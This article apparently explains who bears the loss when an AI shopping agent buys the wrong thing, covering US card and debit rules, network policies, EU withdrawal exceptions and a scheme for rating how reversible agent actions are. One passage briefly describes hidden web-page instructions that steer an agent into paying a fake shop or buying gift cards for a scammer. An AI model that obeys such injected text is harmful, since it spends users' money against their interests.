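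Regulation E gives less protection. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

Reporting theft quickly also matters more with a debit card, as eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* shows. Suppose a user learns on Monday that someone has stolen their card. The thief spends $300 that day and $600 the following Monday. If the user tells the bank by Wednesday, they owe at most $50. If they wait until after the second purchase, they could owe $500.

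| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Debit cards and bank transfers (Regulation E) | Card networks' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorized | The person paying had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The person paying had no actual authority, the consumer hadn't given them access, and the consumer got no benefit | Each network sets its own conditions |
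| Most the user can owe | $50, and usually nothing for online orders | $50 or $500, depending on how soon the user reports a lost or stolen card; no cap on some later losses | Usually nothing, under "zero liability" policies |
| Time to report | No fixed deadline for unauthorized use; 60 days from the statement for billing errors | Two business days after learning of a loss or theft for the $50 cap; 60 days from the statement to avoid uncapped losses | Varies with the type of dispute |

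Losses are uncapped only for payments that a thief makes after the 60 days and before the user reports the problem, and only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them. The lower caps still apply to earlier payments. Federal Reserve examiners have found banks getting this wrong, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*.

The networks' zero-liability policies add to these legal protections. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, the issuer usually refunds the cardholder first. It can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the seller's bank, and through it to the seller, unless the seller can show that the cardholder authorized the purchase.

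### Does an agent have the user's authority?

A user gives an agent actual authority by telling it what to do, as in Davis Wright Tremaine's example of a user who asks for two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday at up to $400 each. Authority can also be implied, as when a user asks for their regular groceries every Sunday and leaves the agent to work out the details. Apparent authority depends on what the user's behaviour leads others to believe. If a user lets an agent log in to a shop account with a saved card, the shop sees an ordinary order from a regular customer.

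The CFPB's commentary leaves the question of authority to state law, but it covers one situation that resembles an agent's mistake. If a cardholder gives a card to a family member or coworker who then spends more than they were supposed to, the cardholder is liable for any charges made before the cardholder tells the creditor that the person may no longer use the card. Regulation E's commentary has the same rule for debit cards and bank transfers, and calls the consumer "fully liable".

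Neither commentary mentions software, and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, sees little doubt that users who share their payment details with an agent have to bear the cost of what it buys, and that their banks do not, whether the agent is a person or software. It makes exceptions for when the user has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments or the bank has broken its own security procedures. Goodwin is slightly less sure about credit cards, saying that apparent authority "arguably" covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

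Davis Wright Tremaine is more cautious, noting that courts haven't yet applied traditional agency law, which governs when one person can act for another, to autonomous AI systems. It expects a dispute to begin with whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, published the white paper *Agentic AI Payments* after a symposium in the fall of 2025. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), the paper also questions whether an AI agent counts as a person with access under Regulation E, and finds Regulation Z's test of apparent authority just as unclear. Chargeflow, which helps sellers fight chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents when it checked in November 2026. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, from another law firm, Fenwick, also calls the federal rules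 on authorization unsettled.

For debit cards, the doubt may help users less than it seems to, because they appear to lose whether the payment is attributed to them or to the company that runs the agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A user could therefore argue that the exclusion for people who were given access doesn't apply. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it, so the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool. If the company made the payment, the exclusion seems to apply, because the company is an organization and the consumer gave it access.

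Credit card users have a better argument, at least when they never asked the agent to buy anything, as with the eggs charged to Geoffrey Fowler's credit card. The commentary on people who exceed their authority applies when the cardholder has granted authority to make credit transactions, and Fowler could say he granted none. His bank could answer that Instacart received a normal order from his own account. It could add that he got the eggs, which makes it harder to argue that he received no benefit. Goodwin's reading would probably put the loss on Fowler, but this is among the easiest of the likely agent mistakes to call unauthorized.

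A user who no longer trusts an agent should disconnect it and also notify the bank. Both commentaries refer to notice to the creditor or financial institution, so turning the agent off in an app's settings may not be enough if it keeps paying. Notice protects the user only against later purchases.

### Disputes about the goods

The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also lets cardholders dispute a purchase they did authorize if they didn't accept the goods or services, or if the seller didn't deliver them "as agreed". The commentary's examples include the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place.

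The dispute procedure is generous to cardholders. They must send the issuer written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, but they don't have to complain to the shop first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue.

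An agent can easily make every mistake on that list, such as ordering twelve lamps instead of one or sending them to the user's old address. But these are billing errors only if the seller departs from what it agreed with the buyer. If an agent orders a black coat and the shop sends a navy one, the user has a good claim. But the shop has delivered as agreed if it sends a navy coat because the agent ordered navy, even if the user asked the agent for black.

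Refusing the parcel probably doesn't change this. The commentary's example is a consumer who rejects goods because they didn't comply with the contract, and the navy coat does comply. Goodwin nevertheless thinks the billing error rule leaves users more room to back out of an agent's purchase than Regulation E does. State law decides whether a buyer has accepted goods, so a user who refuses the coat at the door can at least argue that they never accepted it. Once they've accepted it, they can't use this rule to dispute its quality.

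Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise against the issuer any claim they have against the seller, apart from personal injury and similar wrongs. This too doesn't help when the seller has done nothing wrong, because the cardholder then has no claim to raise. The purchase must generally be for more than $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The cardholder must first have tried to settle the matter with the seller, and can't recover more than the unpaid balance on that purchase.

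Federal law protects debit card users even less. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists unauthorized transfers, wrong amounts and bookkeeping mistakes among the types of error, but not missing or incorrect goods. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), a compliance post for credit unions, also says that Regulation Z lets people recover money for goods that never arrived, but Regulation E doesn't.

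The networks' chargeback categories fill some of this gap for both kinds of card. They cover goods that don't match the seller's description, and purchases that the buyer cancelled or returned without getting the refund the seller owed. The second category can help after an agent's mistake. If the shop accepts returns and the user sends the navy coat back in time but never gets the refund, the user can dispute the charge. The dispute enforces the shop's own return policy, so it doesn't give the user a right to return a coat sold as final.

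A dispute is harder to classify when the merchant delivers what the agent ordered but the agent chose the wrong thing. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight within every limit the user set, but with a one-hour connection to clear customs and recheck bags. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* discusses the same case, in which the card was valid, the agent followed its instructions and the airline charged correctly, yet the ticket is useless. Chargeflow puts purchases of the wrong product somewhere between "not as described" and buyer's remorse, and buyer's remorse isn't grounds for a chargeback.

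New dispute categories could help. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reported that Visa was developing dispute rules for agents, partly because banks feared calls from customers whose requests an agent had misread. But TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, written after Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026, found no code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no place in a dispute file for what the user had asked the agent to do. By November, according to Chargeflow, the networks' agent programs still had no separate dispute process.

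### Visa's rules for agents

Visa has instead written rules for the companies that run agents. It released the framework on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow describes section 4.1.23 of the October 24, 2026 edition, which contains the requirements. An "Agentic Payment Provider" must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions. It may buy only according to criteria the cardholder has defined, its instructions must have an expiry date, and the order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.

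Chargeflow reports that Section 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes. TinyFish quotes similar wording from earlier in the year, which makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow's customers are sellers, who benefit from such a rule, but the two accounts agree on the main point.

Section 4.1.23.10 can't override federal law, even though it seems at first to end most disputes about agents. Visa describes its rules as governing how its "financial institution clients" take part in its system, and a cardholder isn't one of those clients. Under both regulations, an agreement with a consumer can reduce what the consumer owes for an unauthorized payment but can't raise it above the legal limit. If a thief takes over someone's agent and buys a laptop, the bank can't use section 4.1.23.10 to make the cardholder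 pay.

The section matters more where the law already treats the purchase as authorized. A bank may still choose to refund the customer, and is more likely to if it can recover the money from the seller, but Visa's wording gives the seller a reason to resist. According to TinyFish, Visa also requires the cardholder to acknowledge responsibility. If a user accepts such a term when setting up an agent, the bank could later use it as evidence that the agent had authority.

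The provider's duties under Visa's rules don't match the user's rights. Suppose a user sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $160. The provider has broken Visa's rule about following the cardholder's criteria, and Visa can disqualify it from the program. Disqualification may make later purchases safer, but it doesn't return the extra $60. According to Goodwin, the user can bring a claim against the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, even if the provider complied with the network's rules.

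### American Express's promise

American Express made a more generous offer on April 14, 2026, when it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. It called this an industry first. The protection was promised for "the future" and depends on agent registration, which was still in development. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that relatively few people were using agents to buy things.

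The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The customer must pay with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the purchase request that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that request.
- The customer must first start a return with the seller, where that's possible.

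A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. For the navy coat, those charges could include express delivery and return postage, which the EU's right of withdrawal wouldn't fully refund. A claim would also help if the shop refused to take the coat back.

The hardest condition to meet may be showing that the agent deviated from the request. American Express can refuse a claim if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Nilson Report's *Amex to protect cardholders against AI agent errors* (2026) lists the wrong item, size, color or seller among the errors an agent might make, all of which are easy to check against a specific request. But people often delegate shopping because they don't want to be that specific, and someone who asks for a nice winter coat and gets one they find ugly probably has no claim.

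American Express is unusually well placed to cover agents' mistakes. It acts as the issuer, the network and the seller's payment company, so it can compare a customer's request with the order and decide the dispute itself. It also expects sellers to see fewer disputes. However, it's unclear from the published terms whether American Express or the seller would pay for a successful claim, and the company reserves the right to change the terms at any time. A developer should check that the cover is available for that card and agent before telling users that a purchase is protected.

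### Four disputes

The rules are easier to compare when applied to particular purchases. In the table, "planned cover" means the protection American Express announced in April.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card | American Express's planned cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets into the user's agent account and buys a $900 laptop | Refund, usually in full | Refund, less up to $50 or $500 | Not needed, because the ordinary fraud rules apply |
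| The user sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $160 | Probably no refund | Almost certainly no refund | Likely, if the limit was in the authenticated request |
| The user asks for a black coat and the agent buys a navy one | Probably no refund | Almost certainly no refund | Likely, after the user has tried to return it |
| The user approves the coat on screen and later regrets it | No refund | No refund | No refund |

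A scammer could steal through an agent without the user's password, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that lead the agent to buy from a fake shop. The bank might call this an authorized purchase because the user willingly gave the agent access. For credit cards, Regulation Z's commentary counts a purchase as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. For debit cards, Regulation E's commentary mentions only a person who obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. A scammer who tricks the agent obtains neither, so a debit card user would have a harder time disputing the purchase.

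Under the commentary, a cardholder whose helper exceeds their authority is liable for the whole transaction. The user of the overspending agent therefore owes all $160, including the $60 over the limit. A limit that the bank or network enforces before payment protects the user far better, because a purchase over the limit fails.

The user with the navy coat should start with a return, which works regardless of whose mistake it was. Disputing the charge as "not delivered as agreed" would mean telling the bank something untrue about the shop. An agent that handles disputes for its user shouldn't make that claim either, even if it's the one most likely to get a refund.

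Asking the user first can make a mistake harder to dispute, as the approved coat shows. Once the user has pressed "approve" on a screen showing a navy coat, it is hard to argue that the agent lacked authority to buy it, even if the user had asked for black and didn't notice the color. The scan that ChatGPT Wallet requires for each payment, for example, gives the seller excellent evidence of approval. American Express's cover could also become harder to use if the request the customer authenticated was the final basket.

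The user would probably have lost the dispute even if they hadn't approved the navy coat, so this is a weak argument against confirmation. It is a reason for the agent to show the color in large letters when it asks for approval.

### What disputes cost sellers

A refund to the cardholder is often a loss to a seller who did nothing wrong. Goodwin warns of buyer's remorse "dressed up" as a billing error, because a user who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to say they never accepted the goods. The issuer has to investigate, but if it credits the customer, the seller usually pays. Sellers with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

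Nobody knows yet how large this problem will be. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% since 2019. Agents can have caused almost none of them, since Visa's count of its partners' real agent purchases was still in the hundreds in December 2025, according to Chargeflow.

One reply to the sellers is that the risk gives them a reason to check what the buyer agreed to. Davis Wright Tremaine describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol could help them do this. The user's instructions go into a signed record called an Intent Mandate, which can include a price limit and whether the purchase must be refundable. A second record, the Cart Mandate, confirms the purchase. If the Intent Mandate specifies a black coat and the Cart Mandate lists a navy one, software could catch the mistake before anyone ships the coat.

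The reply is strongest for stolen access and overspending, where a good record can show that the user never agreed, and weaker for the one-hour connection. TinyFish points out that the records Visa requires preserve what was processed but not how the agent interpreted the request or why it chose that option. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports advice from a dispute-management company to log the agent's behavior throughout the purchase, not only at checkout. A seller can't do that alone, because most of the relevant behavior happens before the agent reaches the seller's site.

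Sellers can also respond by blocking agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to do this with their existing fraud controls if they have no accepted way to prove authorization. Goodwin notes that large sellers can negotiate contracts that pass the risk to the agent's provider. Small sellers are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so. If sellers had to refund every agent error, users could therefore have fewer small shops to buy from.

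If banks treat the cardholder as responsible for whatever the agent does, the user can't win a dispute, so the seller also has little financial reason to check that the coat matches the request. The agent's provider could check this more easily, since it has both the user's words and the basket. Goodwin thinks existing law leaves open whether the provider has to pay when it gets this wrong. The answer will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

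## Which purchases stay final?

With most final purchases, by the time the buyer wants to undo the purchase, the seller has little chance of finding another customer, or the buyer has already had what they paid for. A shop can sell a returned lamp to someone else, but an airline can't sell a seat on a plane that has already left.

How an agent buys can also make a purchase final. If it books a US flight directly with the airline, the user may have a day to cancel, but the user has no such right if it books the same flight through a travel website. Sellers also tend to charge less for nonrefundable purchases, so an agent that looks only for the lowest price will often make a final purchase.

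### Fares

The European Union's 2011 directive excludes flights, trains, coaches, ferries and other passenger transport from the 14-day right of withdrawal. This is probably because free cancellation close to departure would leave operators with seats they had no time to resell. The directive's rules on order buttons and pre-ticked extras still apply to fares, so if an agent fails to untick an €18 seat reservation, the user can reclaim the €18 but not the fare. Package holidays are also excluded from the right of withdrawal, though separate EU rules let travellers cancel them before departure for a fee.

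A European whose agent books a flight for the wrong date depends on the conditions of the fare. Americans have slightly more protection. Section 259.5 of the federal aviation rules, set out in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, requires airlines to let customers hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours. This applies only to reservations made at least a week before departure, so an agent that books at 10 a.m. on a Monday for a 9 a.m. flight the following Monday misses the deadline by an hour.

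The rule binds foreign airlines as well as US ones. According to Daily Passport, it covers flights to, from or within the United States and applies even to basic economy tickets. Some airlines go further than the rule requires, with American Airlines offering the 24-hour cancellation period on bookings made as late as two days before departure and Alaska Airlines as late as one day before.

Airlines must offer either a free 24-hour hold or a refund, but not both, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. If the airline has chosen to offer holds, an agent that pays at once may get no refund the next day. A hold is also a good way to ask the user first, because it fixes the price for 24 hours and lets the user check the dates before any money moves.

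The right to cancel within 24 hours doesn't include a right to free corrections, such as changing a date or fixing a misspelled name. The user has to cancel, take the refund and book again at the current fare. If an agent books the right outbound flight but the wrong return, and the price depended on buying a round trip, the airline can insist on cancelling both flights, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013). The user then risks paying a higher fare in both directions.

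Under the same guidance, customers must be able to get the full amount back in the original form of payment. An airline may also offer travel credit, but it shouldn't preselect the credit or display it more prominently than the refund. An agent that cancels a booking should look for the refund option.

### Booking through a travel website

According to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*, the 24-hour rule doesn't cover tickets from online travel agencies. An agency may offer a similar policy but doesn't have to, and the user must contact the agency before the airline.

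The rule is less clear about shopping agents. The department describes a travel agent as someone the customer allows to "find and book air travel on your behalf", which also fairly describes a shopping agent. An agent that fills in the airline's own checkout page with the user's name and card is probably making a direct purchase, because the airline is selling to the passenger with nobody in between. If the company behind the agent sells the ticket itself, or sends the order through an online travel agency, the user probably loses the 24-hour window. The user might see the same chat window in both cases and not know which had happened.

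### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 24-hour right survived considerable legal upheaval, but a proposed improvement to it did not. In April 2024, the US Department of Transportation issued a rule on airline fees that would also have required airlines to disclose their 24-hour policy on the last page of the booking process. An agent would then have known before buying whether the airline offered a hold or a refund.

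In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole 2024 rule because the department hadn't followed the required procedure for public comment. In July the department restored the earlier text, which has no such requirement for the last page. Airlines still have to publish the policy in their customer service plans. Under the 2013 guidance, they should also mention it during booking if they discuss limits on refunds, but airlines can ignore guidance more easily than a regulation.

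### Why refunds for cancelled flights don't help

Air tickets may be less safe to buy than US refund rules suggest. Airlines owe refunds in several situations. For example, a passenger can refuse to travel and get a refund if the airline cancels the flight or changes it significantly. A significant change includes arriving at least three hours late on a domestic trip or six on an international one, an extra connection, or a different airport. Online travel agencies must also refund the fare when their name is the one on the customer's card statement.

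All of these refunds depend on something the airline did. Suppose a user asks for a flight on June 12 and the agent books June 21. If the user doesn't take the June 21 flight and it leaves on time, the airline has still provided what it sold. According to the department's guidance for travellers, someone with a non-refundable ticket who decides not to travel gets nothing back when the flight operates as scheduled.

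A user who has missed the 24-hour cancellation window and would get nothing back for cancelling can keep the booking and wait. If the airline later moves the flight by enough, they can refuse the new schedule and claim a full refund. They lose nothing by waiting, but they can't rely on the airline changing the schedule. Otherwise, they can pay to change the date or ask whether the airline will give them credit.

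Even this option is narrowing. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation has extended until July 2027 a policy, begun in December 2025, of not enforcing refunds for flights that an airline merely renumbers. The policy applies if the passenger has a place on the renumbered flight and it operates without a significant change or delay. The law firm adds that the department is working on a rule to change what counts as a cancellation.

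### Hotels, hire cars and events

Under Article 16(l) of the 2011 directive, EU consumers also have no right to withdraw from contracts for accommodation, car rental, catering or leisure services that set a specific date or period. This rule doesn't cover homes that people rent to live in, which the directive excludes altogether.

The exception covers only bookings for a specific date. A spa voucher that the buyer can use at any time doesn't reserve a particular table or room, so the exception shouldn't apply to it. If the agent books Saturday at 2 p.m. at the same spa, the buyer loses the right of withdrawal. An agent buying a present might therefore do well to choose the voucher.

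Agence Europe's *Online purchase of concert tickets* explains that the exception protects organisers from the risk of seats they can't fill. That reasoning was harder to apply in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DM v CTS Eventim AG & Co. KGaA* (2022). A German woman had bought concert tickets through CTS Eventim, a ticket agency, which sent her a voucher from the organiser after the organiser cancelled the concert. She wanted her money back, including the extra costs, and a court in Bremen asked whether she could withdraw from her contract with the agency.

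Her argument had some force, because CTS Eventim sold tickets but did not put on the concert. But the court held that the exception covers an intermediary when the organiser would bear the economic risk of a withdrawal. Härting's *No right of withdrawal for online purchases of tickets* explains that the organiser bore this risk because it had agreed to cover CTS Eventim if buyers demanded repayment.

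The result is a little strange, since the concert wasn't going to happen and there were no seats to fill. But the ruling covers only withdrawal, and buyers may have other claims under national law when the organiser cancels an event. Those claims don't help someone whose agent chose the wrong evening.

The court's reasoning might not cover a reseller that buys tickets with its own money and bears the loss itself. But an agent at the checkout can't see the contract between the ticket seller and the organiser, so it can't tell which sellers these are and should treat every dated ticket as final. The user can still try to resell the ticket or give it away, if the terms allow.

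Hotels differ from concerts because they often sell the right to cancel. Suppose a hotel offers the same room for the same night at two rates:

| | Non-refundable rate | Flexible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €200 | €230 |
| User stays | Pays €200 | Pays €230 |
| User cancels before the deadline | Pays €200 | Pays €0 |

The flexible rate is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above about 13% (€30 divided by €230). If an agent gets one date in a hundred wrong, its mistakes alone don't justify paying the extra €30. But people also fall ill and change their plans, and the user usually knows much more about that than the agent does. The flexible rate doesn't help with a mistake that nobody notices before the cancellation deadline.

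A guest who booked the wrong night at a non-refundable rate can ask the hotel to move the booking. The hotel has no duty to agree, but it may do so if it expects to fill the room on the original night.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the 24-hour airline rule for hotels, but California has a similar law, SB 644, in force since July 2024. Guests who book a hotel or short-term rental in the state at least 72 hours before check-in have 24 hours to cancel without penalty. The law also covers booking websites, so users keep this right when an agent books through one.

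### Digital goods

Someone who buys a digital film can watch it in an evening and has nothing to send back. EU law therefore lets buyers give up the right of withdrawal in return for immediate access. Under Article 16(m), a buyer who pays for digital content loses the right once the supply has begun, but only if they expressly consented to an immediate start and acknowledged that this ends the right. The seller must also have confirmed both in a form the buyer can keep, such as an email.

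At most checkouts, ticking a box gives both the consent and the acknowledgement. An agent that ticks it to get past the page gives up the user's two weeks of protection, even though the user may not open the download until the weekend. If the shop allows it, the agent can leave the box unticked and let the user decide.

As with the order button, it isn't settled whether an agent can give this consent for the user. If it can't, the user could still withdraw and would owe nothing for what they had watched or played. That would be generous to people who told their agent to buy the film and then enjoyed it, so a court may well try to avoid that result.

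An EU court ruling of July 9, 2026 made subscriptions easier to undo. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, Austria's Supreme Court had asked the EU court whether Sky's streaming packages were digital content or a digital service. The classification determines whether consent to an immediate start is enough to end the right of withdrawal. The EU court found that a personalised streaming service is a digital service, so customers who give that consent don't lose the right by doing so.

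E+H's *CJEU on the Right of Withdrawal for Streaming Subscriptions* notes that Sky continuously updated its offering, monitored what users did and recommended content on that basis. Many other subscription services do the same. If an agent takes out a personalised streaming plan at €15 for 30 days and the user withdraws after six, the user generally owes €3 for those six days and gets €12 back. If the agent instead buys a single film for €15 and the user starts to stream it, the user probably gets nothing back.

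British users may not get the same treatment. The Sky and CTS Eventim rulings both came after the UK left the EU's legal system, so UK courts may consider them but don't have to follow them.

Americans who buy downloads depend on the shop's terms, as they do with goods. Even where EU buyers have given up their right of withdrawal, the shop may still offer a refund, and these offers vary between game stores. Under the terms in force in 2025, Valve's Steam store for PC games refunded almost any game if the customer asked within 14 days and had played for less than two hours. Sony's PlayStation Store also allowed 14 days, but gave no refund once the customer had started to download or stream the game, unless the game was faulty.

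If an agent bought the wrong game in a series, a Steam customer could play it for half an hour, notice the mistake and still get a refund. A PlayStation customer would have to notice before the download began, and it might begin within seconds if the console was set to download purchases automatically. An agent buying from a shop with terms like PlayStation's should therefore stop after the payment and leave the download to the user.

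### Made to order, perishable or unsealed

The 2011 directive also excludes goods made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalised, such as curtains cut for a particular window, from the right to withdraw, because few other people would want them. In Möbel Kraft (2020), a customer ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and backed out before anyone had started to make it. The EU court held that the exception had applied from the beginning.

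The court reasoned that legal certainty requires buyers to know when they sign whether they can withdraw, and that this shouldn't depend on how quickly the seller starts work. An agent therefore doesn't have to guess whether production has started, but the buyer loses the grace period that a slow manufacturer would otherwise provide. The buyer can still ask to cancel, and a seller who hasn't started production may agree.

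The directive defines custom-made goods as "non-prefabricated", so a sofa that a customer configures from a standard list of colours probably doesn't count. If the agent has the shop engrave the wrong name on a watch, the purchase is final.

The right of withdrawal also excludes food and flowers that deteriorate quickly, so a supermarket order can be partly final. The user might be able to return the dried pasta but not the fish, though the return postage would probably cost more than the pasta. US shops set their own rules, and many refund spoiled or missing groceries but not ones the customer ordered by mistake.

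If sealed goods aren't suitable for return for health or hygiene reasons, the purchase becomes final when the buyer breaks the seal. Until then, the ordinary 14-day return period applies. In the 2019 slewo case, the EU court held that this exception doesn't cover a mattress, even after the buyer has removed the protective film, because the seller can clean the mattress and sell it again. The directive has a similar rule for sealed music, films and software on disc. For all of these goods, an agent can tell the user to compare the parcel with the order before opening the inner packaging.

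Agents are well suited to bidding, so the auction exception matters for them. It covers public auctions, which the directive defines as ones that consumers can attend in person. An online-only auction doesn't meet that definition, so a buyer who wins a camera from a business in one should be able to withdraw from the purchase.

### Gift cards and cryptocurrency

Taking back a gift card is risky for the seller because anyone who has copied the code can spend the balance. Best Buy, for instance, refuses gift card returns. US federal law generally keeps the money on a card valid for at least five years but doesn't entitle the buyer to a refund. The EU's list of exceptions to its 14-day right to cancel doesn't mention gift cards, so a buyer who hasn't spent the card can probably cancel within that time, although the law isn't entirely clear.

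How much money the user loses on a gift card bought by mistake depends a lot on the shop. A $50 card for the supermarket where they go every week is hardly a loss. But if a scammer has persuaded the agent to buy the card and send the code, the money may be gone within minutes. The user's best chance of saving it is to call the card's issuer at once and ask it to freeze the balance.

Cryptocurrency is different because the payment itself is final, whatever it was for. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank or card network can reverse it. Only the recipient can send the money back, which is unlikely if the agent got one character of the address wrong or paid a fake shop.

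A purchase may be reversible even when the payment isn't. An EU consumer who pays a shop for a coat in cryptocurrency has the same right to withdraw as one who pays by card. The directive doesn't settle whether a refund by the same means of payment is the same number of coins or their value on the day of the purchase, and if the coins lose value over a fortnight, the difference could be larger than the cost of return postage. If the shop refuses to pay, the consumer can't get the money back through a chargeback.

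The directive gives no right of withdrawal for goods and services, such as gold coins, whose prices move with the financial markets. Otherwise, a buyer could wait 13 days and withdraw only if the price had fallen.

### Final purchases compared

The last column gives the time in which a buyer can undo an ordinary mistake, assuming that the seller has done nothing wrong.

| Purchase | EU position | US position | Time to undo it |
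|---|---|---|---|
| Air fare | No right of withdrawal | Free hold or cancellation if the customer books with the airline at least seven days before departure | EU: none unless the fare allows it. US: 24 hours |
| Hotel room for fixed dates | No right of withdrawal | No federal right; California has its own rule | Until the deadline in the rate, if it has one. California: 24 hours if the guest books at least 72 hours ahead |
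| Hire car for fixed dates | No right of withdrawal | Company's terms | Until the deadline in the terms, if they have one |
| Event ticket | No right of withdrawal, including through an intermediary if the organiser bears the risk | Seller's terms | Usually none |
| Downloaded game or film | Right ends when supply begins, if the buyer consented and the seller confirmed it | Store's terms | Steam in 2025: 14 days and under two hours of play. PlayStation in 2025: 14 days, before download |
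| Personalised streaming subscription | Right of withdrawal, with payment for the days used | Service's terms | EU: 14 days |
| Custom-made goods | No right of withdrawal, even before production starts | Seller's terms | None unless the seller agrees |
| Fresh food and flowers | No right of withdrawal | Shop's terms | Often minutes or hours, until the shop prepares the order |
| Sealed hygiene goods | Right ends when the buyer breaks the seal | Shop's terms | EU: 14 days from delivery while sealed |
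| Gift card | Probably a right of withdrawal while unspent | Seller's terms, often no refund | EU: probably 14 days. US: usually none |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Payment is final, though the buyer may be able to withdraw from the purchase | Payment is final; the seller's terms govern any refund | None once the network confirms it |

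## How can an agent tell before paying whether a purchase can be undone?

A shopping agent can't treat a returnable coat differently from a concert ticket unless it knows before paying which one can be returned. It could learn this from labels on the software tools it uses, from the web page it's viewing, or from return terms that shops publish as data. Tool labels and web pages mostly help it recognise that it's about to spend money. Whether a purchase can be refunded depends on the item and the shop, so the published terms are more useful. But they leave a lot out, and a dishonest seller can make them up.

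### Five levels, from harmless to irreversible

Several researchers have sorted agents' actions by how reversible they are. *Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore, describes one detailed scheme, called Reversibility Classes. It covers the commands that agents send to software tools, such as those to edit a file or make a payment. The shopping examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

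| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Shopping example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act without asking | Searching for coats |
| R1, restorable | The user or agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | Editing a private shopping list |
| R2, compensable | A known further step makes up for the action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved | Booking a room that the agent can cancel for a set fee |
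| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Buying a coat that the user has to post back |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | Buying a ticket for tonight's concert |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The user, or the agent acting for them, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no one else can have seen, received or acted on the change.

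A purchase always fails the last condition, because the seller has received the order. A hotel booking with free cancellation, which most people would call reversible, is therefore only compensable under this scheme. A coat that the user has to post back is one level worse, because recovery requires a person to act. The class can also depend on whether the agent can cancel the order itself.

Waghmare and Sufi also point out that a refund doesn't prove an action is compensable, because their scheme requires the full loss from a mistake to be known and limited. Buying the wrong wedding shoes might not meet that standard, even if the store refunds the price.

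To classify a command, their software looks up the tool in a registry and starts by assuming the command does the most serious thing the tool can do. A rule can lower the class if the command's details show that it does less, such as only previewing a change to a file. A tool that isn't in the registry and has no trusted label counts as irreversible. This would work for shopping if each order command stated the return terms of the goods. If the command contains only a basket number, a rule has no details to check.

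The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, but only 18 in R2, which would include purchases that the agent can cancel for a fee.

The paper acknowledges that these classes are uncertain. Its registry was drafted with AI assistance and reviewed only by Sufi himself. He looked at 150 tools and rated 148, but 139 of those ratings were proposed by an AI and he approved them in batches. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. Of the 18 tools the registry classed as compensable, he agreed on five, rated 11 as harder to undo, and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Neither set of ratings is a reliable answer key, but the gap suggests that people will find it hard to agree on what counts as compensable.

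### What standard tool labels leave out

Many tools already carry simpler labels from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. A shop could use it to offer agents one tool for searching its catalogue and another for placing orders. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four yes-or-no hints that a tool's provider can attach:

- whether the tool only reads information
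- whether its changes are destructive, as opposed to adding something
- whether an agent can safely repeat the same command
- whether the tool deals with the outside world.
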